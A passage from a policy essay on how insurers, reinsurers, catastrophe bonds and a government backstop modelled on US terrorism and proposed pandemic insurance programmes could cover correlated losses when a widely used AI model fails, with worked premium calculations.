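The insurer would pass most of its provider-failure cover to reinsurers, and this is where the cost could fall sharply. In the worked example, insurers set aside $20 billion for a model failure with a 1% yearly chance and used the money for nothing else. That pushed the premium to nine times the expected loss. Suppose instead that reinsurers use the same $20 billion to back several unrelated catastrophes, each with a 1% yearly chance of costing $20 billion. They run out of money only if two happen in the same year:

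| Catastrophes sharing the $20 billion | Yearly chance of two or more | Premium per deployer for $2 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the model failure alone) | None | $180,000 |
| 2 | 0.01% | $100,000 |
| 5 | 0.10% | $52,000 |
| 10 | 0.43% | $36,000 |

With ten catastrophes, the chance that the capital runs out is still below 0.5%, the European solvency standard. Premiums for each catastrophe cover a tenth of the cost of the capital, so the deployer's $36,000 premium consists of $20,000 for its expected loss and $16,000 for capital. In general, if the same capital covers *k* equally large and equally likely catastrophes, the ratio of premium to expected loss falls from 1 + *r*/*p* to 1 + *r*/(*kp*), where *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *p* is the yearly probability of each catastrophe.

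Deployers' losses can be perfectly correlated with one another and still be cheap to insure, as long as they are uncorrelated with the other risks their insurers and investors hold. This is the best reply to the claim that correlation makes the premium unaffordable.

The result in the table is somewhat optimistic. With ten catastrophes, investors would lose their capital in about one year in ten instead of one in 100, so they would probably want a return of more than 8%. If they wanted 16%, the premium would rise to $52,000. Reinsurers would also have to find nine other unrelated catastrophes of the right size to insure. Cyberattacks would not qualify, since the same cloud outage could cause claims under both cyber and AI policies, and reinsurers already hold about half of the cyber insurance market.

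Leung and colleagues reject the comparison with hurricanes for a different reason. A storm begins outside the insured businesses and does damage that rises with its measurable strength, whereas a model failure has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. Because this makes a failure's probability and cost much harder to estimate, reinsurers would add a margin for error to their premiums, but they could still balance AI risk against earthquake risk.

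### Six ways to organise the cover

Leung and colleagues compare six structures for dealing with a failure at a model provider, and rank them by the order in which they expect them to form:

| Order | Structure | Obstacle it eases | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indemnities, in which developers promise to pay certain claims against customers | Uncertain legal costs of claims over copyright and outputs | Does nothing about correlation |
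| 2 | Backup providers, supported by contractual promises | Dependence on one model | The backup has to work in practice |
| 3 | An insurer owned by its policyholders | Cost: members pay routine losses and buy cover only for large ones | Members need similar AI risks and set their own standards |
| 4 | A reinsurance pool shared by many insurers | Correlation and cost, across the insurers' combined policies | Hard to define who belongs in it |
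| 5 | Catastrophe bonds | Lack of insurance capital for the largest losses | No accepted trigger |
| 6 | A government backstop | Losses too large for private capital | High moral hazard and political cost |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud already offer indemnities, but Leung and colleagues expect them to stay narrow because no developer will accept open-ended liability for what its customers do. Deployers can arrange backups through ordinary purchasing. Neither indemnities nor backups require a new insurance market or a new law.

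Backups and a mix of providers reduce the capital that insurers need. If half of the 10,000 deployers used a second model with an independent 1% chance of failure each year, the expected loss would still be $200 million a year, but the worst year in 200 would cost $10 billion instead of $20 billion. An insurer can get some of this benefit by limiting how many customers it accepts on each model, even if no customer changes its setup. The benefit would be lost if a fault in a shared cloud service made both models fail.

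Leung and colleagues think insurers owned by their policyholders could suit industries whose members use AI in similar ways. Law firms, for example, could pay for one another's small errors and buy reinsurance for anything larger. But firms that do similar work may also choose the same model, in which case a defect in it would affect every member. Frontier developers, rather than deployers, could own such an insurer, which would change who pays.

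A reinsurance pool reduces correlation only if its members' customers use different models, or if it passes much of the risk to investors with other holdings. If ten insurers each have 1,000 customers on one model, and each insurer stands to lose $2 billion when the model fails, combining their policies produces one pool that stands to lose $20 billion. The pool would still help its members share data, agree on one definition of a failure and buy cover together.

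No structure yet exists to cover the combined losses of many deployers. Leung and colleagues argue that this is partly because no AI failure has been serious enough to persuade insurers and governments that the problem is more than hypothetical.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets investors outside the insurance industry take on part of a disaster's cost. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue these bonds to cover extreme AI disasters, such as an attack on a power grid. A reinsurer could also issue them to cover claims from deployers.

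The issuer sets up a separate legal entity to hold the investors' money in safe assets. In a normal year, the investors receive a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If the trigger occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the losses, and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Because the money is already set aside, the payout doesn't depend on whether the investors can pay after a loss.

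Investors in catastrophe bonds want to be paid much more than the expected loss. AI Frontiers calculates the coupon as the expected yearly loss plus a multiple of that loss. The multiple has been roughly two to five for past catastrophe bonds, and AI Frontiers assumes four to six for AI because the risk is so uncertain. With an expected loss of 2% a year, the coupon would be 10% to 14% of the sum covered.

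At the same multiples, the worked example's expected loss of 1% a year would mean a coupon of 5% to 7%, or $100,000 to $140,000 per deployer for $2 million of cover. That is less than the $180,000 for insurance capital that backs nothing else, but about three to four times the $36,000 for capital shared among ten catastrophes. Bonds would make most sense for the part of the loss that reinsurers won't take.

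The amounts available may be small. AI Frontiers estimates that if five large developers each paid $10 million a year, this would support bonds of $350 million to $500 million. It suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The first estimate is based on what developers might be willing to spend and doesn't account for how much investors would buy, and no calculation supports the second. Insurers have already issued such bonds for cyber risk, but Trout and colleagues say the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

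Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. AI Frontiers acknowledges that a serious AI disaster would probably cut the price of AI shares, so investors would lose on their bonds and their shares together. It suggests they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Investors would want a higher coupon to cover the cost of that protection.

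AI Frontiers also argues that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors didn't understand the risk. Trout and colleagues consider this lack of understanding a serious problem, because developers know far more about their models than investors do, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before a bond could sell at a sensible price.

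### The plan for limits in the billions

Trout and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for a private market. They believe that by 2030 a large company could buy affirmative AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars, up from at most $50 million in mid-2026. The company would buy this cover as a tower, a stack of policies from different insurers in which each policy starts to pay when the one below it runs out.

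Trout and colleagues' plan has eight parts: shared incident data, research on accumulation, technical standards, clearer contracts, better selection of customers, pricing, monitoring, and incident and claims handling. Most would help insurers tell careful deployers from careless ones. For a common-mode failure, the research on accumulation matters most. Nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same few models, cloud companies or software tools. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to build scenarios that define an event, trace how claims would spread and estimate the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years.

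They also want model providers to share data with insurers, including which version of a model each customer uses. This would greatly reduce the problem of hidden use and let insurers see changes in their exposure during the year instead of at renewal. It would work only if providers and their customers agreed to share the information.

One pricing formula multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability, the customer's use of AI, and factors for the system's design, the industry and accumulation, then adds a profit margin. In the worked example, the accumulation factor would be 9 if the insurer's capital backed only the model failure and 1.8 if ten catastrophes shared that capital. The right factor therefore depends mainly on what else the insurer and its reinsurers cover, so the same deployer could cost one insurer much more to cover than another.

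Insurers have helped reduce accidents before, which supports the plan. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became an informal condition for insurance. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling data on claims and using it to write safer procedures. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. But house fires and these deaths are mostly separate accidents, so the precedents are better evidence that insurers can help reduce everyday AI errors than that they can cover a failure of the whole model.

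Nuclear power is a closer comparison. Trout and colleagues report that insurers, with almost no accident records, put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor runs. A later study found this roughly right, whereas a government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. So insurers can sometimes price a rare disaster without much data. But the nuclear insurers had their own engineers inspecting the plants, and a reactor changes far more slowly than an AI model.

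The 2030 target reflects a belief about what insurers could achieve together, but Trout and colleagues say that competition normally prevents them from cooperating. Each insurer wants to keep its data private because better data lets it price risks that others can't. Trout and colleagues argue that this motive is weaker for AI, which changes so much every few months that old data becomes nearly worthless. That may be true, but data that loses its value so quickly also makes the shared database less valuable.

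The target also concerns how much coverage one company can buy, not how much insurers could pay for one event. If 20 companies each had $1 billion of coverage for the failure of the same model, insurers would owe them $20 billion. Larger limits for each customer therefore increase what insurers could owe for one event, unless the policies exclude failures at model providers. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from these failures, including outages and defects, for now and eventually covering them separately, perhaps through a dedicated pool.

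In a separate part of their report, on catastrophes, they expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI supply-chain failures that cost less than $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones. The $20 billion failure in the worked example falls in the range where they expect some private cover. For larger disasters, they propose combining catastrophe bonds, a developer-owned insurer, special liability rules and a government backstop. Private insurers would pay the first part of the loss and handle the claims.

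Trout and three co-authors work for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in this market because it sells AI insurance. AIUC also runs AIUC-1, one of four AI standards that the report compares. Two of the four, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, are part of the company's founding team (Fortune, 2025). The report discloses the conflict beside the comparison, and most of its other authors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies. According to Rosanes, some people in the industry have cited AIUC's commercial interest when questioning whether the warnings are overstated.

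AIUC's conflict of interest matters most for the claims that specialist cover will grow quickly and that insurers should reward audited standards, since AIUC would profit from both. It matters less for the advice to exclude provider failures, which limits what AIUC could sell. That advice may be the report's strongest evidence on common-mode failures, because it comes from people who want the market to grow. But insurers and brokers would benefit if a government covered the largest losses, so their case for a backstop deserves more caution.

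### What a $200,000 cap would leave uninsured

Suppose the private market develops roughly as its supporters hope, and each of the 10,000 deployers buys $200,000 of cover for a failure at its model provider. If the model then fails and each deployer loses $2 million, insurers pay $2 billion in total and the deployers bear the remaining $18 billion.

This cover could be quite cheap. If the capital behind it backed nothing else, each deployer would pay $18,000 a year. If the same capital also backed cover for nine unrelated catastrophes of the same size, the price would fall to $3,600, of which $2,000 is the expected loss. Insurers might sell it at a profit and stay solvent after the failure, yet pay only a tenth of the damage.

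Insurers would pay even less if losses were uneven. If 9,000 deployers lost $100,000 each and the other 1,000 lost $19.1 million each, the total would still be $20 billion. Insurers would pay the smaller losses in full, apart from any retention, and $200,000 towards each of the larger ones. They would pay $1.1 billion in all, leaving deployers with the other $18.9 billion. A cap like this does very little for businesses that depend heavily on the model, though it does protect those that use it only for minor tasks.

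Raising the cap from $200,000 to $1 million per policy would increase insurers' payout to $10 billion, but they would need five times as much capital and charge five times the premium. Catastrophe bonds could cover some of the remaining loss. Even if they reached $5 billion, the top of AI Frontiers' range, and all of it covered this one failure, deployers with a $200,000 cap would still bear $13 billion.

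Some of that loss may not need insurance. If $18 billion were spread evenly across 10,000 businesses, each would lose $1.8 million. A company with yearly sales of $500 million could probably absorb that, but one with sales of $5 million might have to close.

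## The case for a public backstop modelled on terrorism insurance

Under a backstop, the government pays part of insured losses above a set level. A backstop alone would therefore not cover the $18 billion of uninsured losses that deployers bore in the last example. Insurers would first have to sell fuller cover, and the backstop could then help them pay the claims. The United States has combined fuller cover with a backstop for terrorism since 2002.

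### How terrorism cover disappeared and came back

Before September 2001, standard commercial policies covered terrorism whether or not they mentioned it, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Much of this cover was silent, and insurers had charged little or nothing for it. The attacks cost the industry roughly $32 billion, and reinsurers bore a large part of that. Reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from renewed contracts, so insurers faced carrying the whole risk themselves. The Insurance Services Office, which drafted this year's generative-AI exclusions, also drafted exclusions for terrorism, which most states approved within months.

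The loss of terrorism cover quickly affected property lenders. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002, and insurers went back to selling it. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the Mortgage Bankers Association puts outstanding commercial mortgage debt at $5.02 trillion and warns that buildings without terrorism cover would be harder to finance, buy and sell.

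No attack has ever triggered a payment under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), so its record shows only that a promise of public money can bring insurers back to a market. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a 2019 Congressional Research Service review and a 2024 Treasury report, both of which found a stronger private market for terrorism insurance. Nobody knows how smoothly the Treasury would pay claims after a large attack.

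### From the duty to offer cover to recoupment

TRIA requires insurers in the commercial lines it covers to offer terrorism cover with much the same terms and limits as their cover for other causes of loss, though customers may decline it. It also voided the terrorism exclusions in force when it passed. A similar law for AI would stop an insurer from selling a $2 million policy with a $200,000 sublimit for failures at a model provider. Congress would need to word it carefully, because an insurer that excluded all AI-related losses could argue that it was treating provider failures like any other AI loss.

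After an attack, the Treasury secretary consults the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security and decides whether to certify it as an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (with a few exceptions for American aircraft, ships and missions abroad), and be an attempt to coerce the population or the government. An accidental model failure can't meet the last condition, and even a malicious one may not. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* summarises a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which concluded that many cyberattacks might not qualify as violent or coercive, and that the location requirement could be harder to apply when the damage is in a computer network.

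The secretary can't certify an attack that causes $5 million or less in property and casualty losses. Even after certification, the government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in the year.

Each insurer has a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before in all the lines that TRIA covers, including ordinary fire and liability premiums as well as any charge for terrorism cover. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays the other 20%. Neither has to pay for insured losses beyond $100 billion in a year, so policyholders would bear the rest. Carpenter and colleagues mention one modelled attack on nuclear power plants in which losses exceeded $240 billion.

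Insurers pay the government nothing in advance. If the Treasury has to pay, it recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies in the covered lines, including those of businesses that declined terrorism cover. This is recoupment, and the amount that the Treasury must collect is

1.4 × (the smaller of *L* and *M*, minus *I*)

where *L* is the year's insured losses, *I* is the part that insurers bore themselves, and *M* is an industry-wide retention. *M* equals the average, over the previous three years, of all insurers' deductibles added together, and has been more than $40 billion since 2020. If insurers have already borne more than *M*, the Treasury doesn't have to collect anything. It may choose to recover the rest of what it paid, with a surcharge of at most 3% of premiums a year.

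### The $20 billion failure under TRIA's rules

Suppose Congress creates an identical programme for AI, and the model in the worked example fails. Each of the 10,000 deployers loses $2 million and is fully insured, so insured losses total $20 billion. Their insurers' deductibles add up to $8 billion. Insurers pay that $8 billion plus 20% of the remaining $12 billion, a total of $10.4 billion, and the Treasury pays the other $9.6 billion.

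Since $20 billion is less than the industry-wide retention, the formula gives 1.4 × ($20 billion − $10.4 billion), or $13.44 billion. Commercial policyholders therefore repay everything the Treasury spent, plus a markup of $3.84 billion. If the covered policies brought in $250 billion of premiums a year, a surcharge of about 1.8% for three years would raise that amount. A bakery with $10,000 of premiums would pay about $180 a year in surcharges, even if it had never used AI.

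The result is very different for larger losses. This table assumes an industry-wide retention of $50 billion:

| Insured loss | Assumed deductibles | Insurers pay | Treasury pays | Surcharge the Treasury must collect | Cost the Treasury may choose to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Any | $150 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $10.4 billion | $9.6 billion | $13.44 billion | Nothing |
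| $100 billion | $20 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | $19.6 billion | $50 billion |

For the $20 billion failure, the programme works like an emergency loan that other businesses repay. Only much larger failures could cost taxpayers a lot of money. This helps to explain why, according to the Congressional Record, the Congressional Budget Office expects that the House bill extending TRIA would raise both spending and revenue by several billion dollars, yet reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion.

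The backstop would make cover cheaper because insurers would need access to $10.4 billion of capital instead of $20 billion. At the same 8% annual cost of capital, each deployer's premium would fall from $180,000 to $93,600 if the capital backed nothing else, or from $36,000 to $18,720 if ten unrelated catastrophes shared it.

Other policyholders would pay for part of this saving. With a 1% yearly chance of failure, they could expect to pay an average of $134 million a year in surcharges, or $13,440 for each deployer. Adding this to the premium gives the full cost of the cover:

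| Capital behind the cover | Cost per deployer without a backstop | Premium with a backstop | Expected surcharge on others | Full cost with a backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs only the model failure | $180,000 | $93,600 | $13,440 | $107,040 |
| Shared among ten catastrophes | $36,000 | $18,720 | $13,440 | $32,160 |

A backstop saves a great deal if insurers can't spread the risk. If they can, it saves rather little and mostly moves the cost from deployers to other businesses. The case for it therefore depends on how much of this risk reinsurers will take. If Trout and colleagues are right that private cover will run out only at about $50 billion, a programme that starts paying at $200 million starts far too early, and one that starts in the tens of billions would displace much less private cover.

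The deductible also affects large and small insurers differently. An insurer with $10 billion of premiums in the covered lines has a $2 billion deductible. If 1,000 of its customers lose $2 million each, it receives nothing. A specialist with $50 million of premiums and the same 1,000 customers has a $10 million deductible, but it also pays 20% of the losses above that, for a total of $408 million, more than eight times its yearly premiums. Without reinsurance, it would probably fail and leave customers unpaid. A programme for AI would need to cap a small insurer's share or require it to prove that it could pay.

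Basing the deductible on AI premiums alone could leave the Treasury paying most of the loss, though it seems fairer to an insurer that sells little AI cover. If all AI premiums came to $300 million a year, the combined deductible would be $60 million, and the Treasury would pay almost $16 billion of the $20 billion.

### The insurance that TRIA leaves out

TRIA covers most commercial property and liability insurance, including workers' compensation and directors' and officers' policies. It excludes all personal insurance and several commercial lines, such as professional liability, medical malpractice, commercial motor, surety, and life and health insurance. Since 2016 the Treasury has treated stand-alone cyber policies as eligible if insurers report them under a covered line.

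For AI claims, the gaps would be serious:

| Claim after a model failure | Policy it would probably reach | Would TRIA's list include it? |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer loses sales during an outage | Cyber | Yes, if the policy is eligible |
| A defective product injures people | General liability | Yes |
| Shareholders sue over statements about AI | Directors and officers | Yes |
| A law firm's client loses money over a missed deadline | Professional liability | No |
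| A patient suffers harm from a wrong diagnosis | Medical malpractice | No |
| A delivery van driven by AI crashes | Commercial motor | No |

If an update caused a model to misread renewal dates in contracts, it would lead to thousands of claims on professional liability policies, which TRIA does not cover. A backstop that covered the same lines of insurance as TRIA would therefore work much better for outages than for defects in a model's output. Congress could add more lines, but their insurers have never contributed to TRIA's recoupment and might object to paying for other people's AI failures.

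The backstop shares only losses that an insurance policy covers. Snape (2026), in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America’s terrorism backstop*, warns that policy exclusions and the uncertain treatment of cyberterrorism could leave businesses exposed despite the federal programme.

### Charging in advance, as Britain does

Britain's scheme, Pool Re, was set up in 1993, after IRA bombs in the City of London had driven reinsurers out of terrorism cover. Each member insurer bears terrorism losses up to a set amount and pays Pool Re a premium to cover the rest. Pool Re has built up a fund of several billion pounds, buys some private reinsurance, and pays the British Treasury for a guarantee. If the fund ran out, the Treasury would lend it the money to pay claims, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums. It has paid claims from several attacks without using the guarantee.

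In the worked example, this approach would charge deployers for the government's $9.6 billion share before any failure. The expected cost of that share is $96 million a year, or $9,600 per deployer. Without interest, a fund collecting that amount each year would take 100 years to reach $9.6 billion. For decades, the government's guarantee would still have to supply most of the money after a failure.

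The main benefit of charging in advance is that the businesses that use AI pay, rather than the bakery. Deployers could also pay less if they arranged a good backup. The price is hard to set because nobody knows whether the yearly chance of failure is 1% or 0.1%. At 0.1%, the charge would be $960 per deployer, a tenth of the charge at 1%. Even that would recover some money from the model's users, and the scheme could collect any shortfall later.

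### The proposal for a cyber programme

The most developed American proposal for a new backstop concerns cyber insurance. In a comment to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, argues that the market can't mature fast enough by itself. Its main reason is that losses are correlated across companies that share operating systems and cloud providers, which keeps premiums high and limits how much coverage insurers can sell. The foundation adds that AI tools for finding software flaws make the problem more urgent, because one discovery could expose thousands of organisations at once.

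Only the government, on this view, can both absorb a loss of that size and recover the money later from the whole industry. The proposed programme would have these parts:

- The government would pay only when losses across the industry passed a set total. No official would have to certify the event.
- Each insurer would bear a retention and a small share of its losses above it, and the law would cap the government's total payments.
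- The Treasury would set the retention and the shares by regulation, so it could change them as the market grew.
- Recoupment would pay for the programme at first, because prepaid premiums are hard to set without loss data.
- Insurers would have to share anonymised data on incidents in order to take part.

As evidence of market failure, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies compares a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016 with about $3 billion in American cyber insurance claims in 2023. Correlation isn't necessarily the cause of this large gap. Many businesses don't buy cyber insurance, as the foundation acknowledges, and few companies require it of those they deal with. A backstop would increase uptake only to the extent that it lowered premiums.

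Reinsurers can use the same capital to back unrelated risks. The comment also overlooks this, and goes too far when it says that private reinsurance can't solve the problem because reinsurers face the same correlated losses whichever insurers they cover. A better question is how much of that capital investors will commit to cyber or AI risk, and so far they have not committed much.

The proposed cyber programme would cover only risks that insurers already cover. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies contrasts this with TRIA, which had to reverse insurers' exclusion of terrorism, whereas cyber insurance is an active market that needs more capacity. AI is in between, because insurers still cover it under policies that don't mention it but are getting permission to exclude it. If those exclusions spread, a backstop limited to existing cover would have little left to support, and AI would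 need something closer to TRIA's requirement that insurers offer terrorism cover. If competition keeps insurers from using the exclusions, the cyber design would fit better and interfere less with what insurers sell.

### Pricing an imagined catastrophe

Carpenter and colleagues want to copy a different part of TRIA, the annual data call, in which the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. The data call began in 2016 and became compulsory in 2017 for all insurers except those earning less than $10 million from the covered lines. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

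In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, others use malicious software to attack a large cloud provider, which restores service within 168 hours. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected. Each insurer calculates its total losses and divides them into six categories, including the amount within its deductible, its share of the losses above that, and the amount the government would owe. A contractor combines the results so that the Treasury sees totals without insurers' names.

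Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI risk needs this exercise because there are hardly any past AI catastrophes from which to estimate losses. War games already produce AI disaster scenarios but seldom put a figure on the damage, which insurers have the staff and models to do. A government can also require nearly the whole industry to take part. More than 700 insurers did so in 2017, by one estimate, compared with 57 in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023. Repeating the exercise also helps, since the Treasury and insurers have had 11 rounds to improve the questions and methods.

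The whole terrorism programme, including the data call, costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. That excludes what several hundred insurers spend on responding to the data call, but it is still tiny compared with a possible $20 billion loss.

An AI version could require each insurer to estimate what it would owe if a particular model were unavailable for three days, or had misread dates for a month before anyone noticed. Many insurers couldn't do this at first, but the requirement would give them a reason to find out which models their customers use. It would also make them decide which of their policies would cover such losses, which would reveal some silent cover. The current scenario is already useful because an attack on a large cloud provider would also stop many AI agents.

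However, the data call measures only the size of a loss, so it could test whether a failure would cost $20 billion but not whether the yearly chance is 1%. For the same reason, the essay's claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears is only half convincing. Insurers estimate the cost of whatever scenario the Treasury gives them, however unlikely. Their estimates might show that a frightening scenario would cost less than people assumed, but someone else would have to judge whether it could happen.

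The data call has the strongest case at present of all the ideas borrowed from terrorism insurance. Unlike the rest of TRIA, it doesn't commit the government to paying anyone. Congress could require one for AI well before deciding whether to create a backstop, and use the results to choose where the backstop should start.

### Where renewal stands

TRIA's programme expires on 31 December 2027. Congress has extended it four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it again (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*), and the Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would extend the programme to 2034, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes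 TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

The House then scheduled the Senate's bill for 8 December 2026, alongside ten bills to name post offices, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026). It chose a procedure used for measures with broad support, which requires a two-thirds majority and allows no amendments from the floor. If the House passes the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president.

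The House's bill mentions neither cyber nor AI. It would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. The Treasury would have to announce a certification review within 30 days of starting it and normally finish within another 90, though it could take up to a year from the date of the damage. Hermann reports that a committee rejected, by 49 votes to 2, a proposal to cut the federal share to 70%, raise the $200 million threshold to $250 million and study an annual fee for insurers. Congress is evidently reluctant to change a programme that insurers, lenders and builders all like.

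The debate about cyber coverage is running alongside the bills. The Treasury asked for comments on cyber losses for its 2026 report on the programme. The Government Accountability Office suggested that if Congress wanted to cover cyberterrorism, it might need a separate programme with clearer triggers and security requirements. AI has been discussed mostly as something that makes cyberattacks worse. Carpenter and colleagues are an exception, and they propose a new exercise rather than an amendment to TRIA. An extension to 2034 would therefore leave accidental AI failures without a federal backstop unless Congress passed another law.

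### Accidents, frequent failures and the question of who pays

One objection is that a government that agreed to share AI losses might end up paying for ordinary software faults every month. Terrorism is deliberate and large attacks are rare, while many AI failures are accidents and small ones happen all the time.

Retentions can prevent most of that. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies addresses the same problem in cyber insurance, where most losses are small and steady, and would leave those losses entirely to private insurers. If the threshold were, say, $5 billion, the Treasury would never pay for a chatbot giving one customer a wrong price, however often that happened. But the threshold has to apply to a single event, because a thousand unrelated failures costing $5 million each also add up to $5 billion, and insurers can handle those through ordinary pooling. The programme would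 therefore need a rule for deciding which losses had the same cause.

A backstop would be less necessary if very large failures turned out to be frequent. If the failure in the worked example came once in ten years instead of once in 100, the premium would be 1.8 times the expected loss instead of nine times, even with capital that backed nothing else. Insurers would also have some experience to base their prices on. The surcharges would become a burden, because a $20 billion failure every ten years would cost commercial policyholders an average of $1.34 billion a year under TRIA's formula. Deployers and developers ought to pay for such a regular risk as part of their normal costs.

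The difference between a deliberate act and an accident matters more for deciding who should pay. Terrorists can't compensate their victims, and a government's own security and foreign policy affects the chance of an attack, so there is a fair argument for spreading the cost across the whole economy. An AI model, though, comes from a company that designed it, tested it and earns money from it. TRIA gives the government the right to sue those responsible for losses it has paid, but liability caps in developers' contracts would probably limit what it could recover through deployers' claims. The developer of the failed model might then pay little more of the $13.44 billion than any other company with similar insurance. Congress could avoid this by keeping TRIA's deductibles, federal share and cap but imposing the surcharge on AI companies and their customers instead.

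## The case for a public programme modelled on pandemic insurance plans

TRIA pays for insured losses only up to $100 billion a year. That amount would have covered less than two weeks of the business losses that American insurers estimated early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, insurers and members of Congress drew up plans for the government to bear most or all of the cost of these larger losses. Congress adopted none of them, but they are still useful for AI because losing a widely used model for a long time could also leave thousands of businesses short of income for months.

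### Why insurers called pandemic closures uninsurable

Business interruption insurance replaces the income a business loses while it can't operate. It normally pays only after physical damage, such as a fire. *Pandemic Risk* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that at the end of 2019 about 98% of these policies required physical loss and about 83% excluded viruses. By November 2020, American businesses had filed about 210,000 pandemic claims. Insurers had paid about 3,600 of them, for a total of $420 million.

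Insurers argued that they could not have covered much more. Charles Chamness, who led an association of mutual insurers, called pandemics "too widespread, too severe, and too unpredictable" to underwrite, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance groups unveil the Business Continuity Protection Program* (2020). Unlike a fire, a pandemic closes most restaurants in the same month and may keep them closed for several more. Past outbreaks are a poor guide to the cost of the next one, which depends on how the disease spreads and how consumers and governments respond. According to some analyses that GAO reviewed, closure orders also aren't accidents, because governments choose to issue them.

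An insurers' association estimated that pandemic closures cost small American businesses between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021), a report by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research organisation, compares this with the roughly $800 billion that American home, car and business insurers held against future losses of every kind. Paying for all the closures would have used up that money in two to three months. Only 30% to 40% of small businesses buy business interruption cover, but even their share of the losses would have been $76.5 billion to $172.4 billion a month, while insurers collected about $6 billion a month in commercial property premiums.

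The association had a reason to publish a high figure because its members were then refusing claims. The estimate also seems to date from the first weeks, when closures were at their worst. Later evidence still supports the basic point. GAO notes that four federal relief programmes gave small businesses about $1.2 trillion, more than the $1 trillion of capital that American property and casualty insurers held at the end of 2022.

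Executives at Chubb, the insurer Farmers and the broker Marsh disagreed that pandemics were uninsurable, arguing that insurers could take part of the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that life insurers, which had modelled pandemics for years, came through fairly well. Cyber insurers had not expected a pandemic to affect them, and their claims rose sharply when criminals took advantage of the move to remote work. Trout concludes that insurers price rare disasters reasonably well once they recognise them. This is a good reason to model AI failures now, but better modelling would not have given insurers the capital to pay for months of pandemic closures.

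### The American plans

The *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020*, a bill Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced that May, kept most of TRIA's structure. The health secretary would have had to certify a public health emergency, and insured losses would have had to exceed $250 million. Each insurer would then have paid a deductible equal to 5% of its previous year's premiums, and the government would have paid 95% of its losses above that. Federal payments would have stopped once insured losses reached $750 billion in a year. The bill would have covered income lost to government orders as well as to the disease itself.

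Unlike TRIA, the 2020 bill would have let insurers choose whether to take part. Those that did would have had to offer pandemic cover in all their business interruption policies, on much the same terms as their other cover. The government would not have charged them for its share of the risk (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2020) or recovered its costs through a surcharge afterwards. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation describes the deductible as 5% of premiums for the pandemic programme. The bill's definition includes most commercial property and casualty premiums, so insurers would have paid considerably more before federal help began.

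Insurance trade groups opposed the bill and proposed a Business Continuity Protection Program instead. A business could have chosen cover of up to 80% of its payroll, benefits and operating costs for three months, but would have had to buy it at least 90 days before an emergency. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that a presidential declaration would have released the money automatically, without anyone assessing the loss. Insurance agents would have sold the cover, but the government would have carried all the risk. If every small business had joined, three months of payments could have cost the government between $612 billion and about $1 trillion.

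Chubb's plan treated small and large firms differently. Firms with up to 500 employees would have received a fixed sum based on three months' payroll after a 14-day wait, and every insurer that sold business interruption cover would have had to take part. For larger firms, insurers could have chosen whether to join, and a new public reinsurer would have carried most of the risk. Small firms that declined the cover would have had to give up any claim to other federal pandemic aid. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation doubts that any government would have enforced that condition during a crisis.

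Maloney tried again with the *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2021*, which required insurers to participate. It added a fixed payment towards 180 days of payroll and fixed costs. A business would have received this payment if the Treasury certified an emergency and a state or local government closed its industry. According to IA Magazine's *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act Reintroduced in House*, the new version dropped the insurers' deductible and the $750 billion cap.

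| Plan | What a business would receive | What insurers would pay | What the government would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
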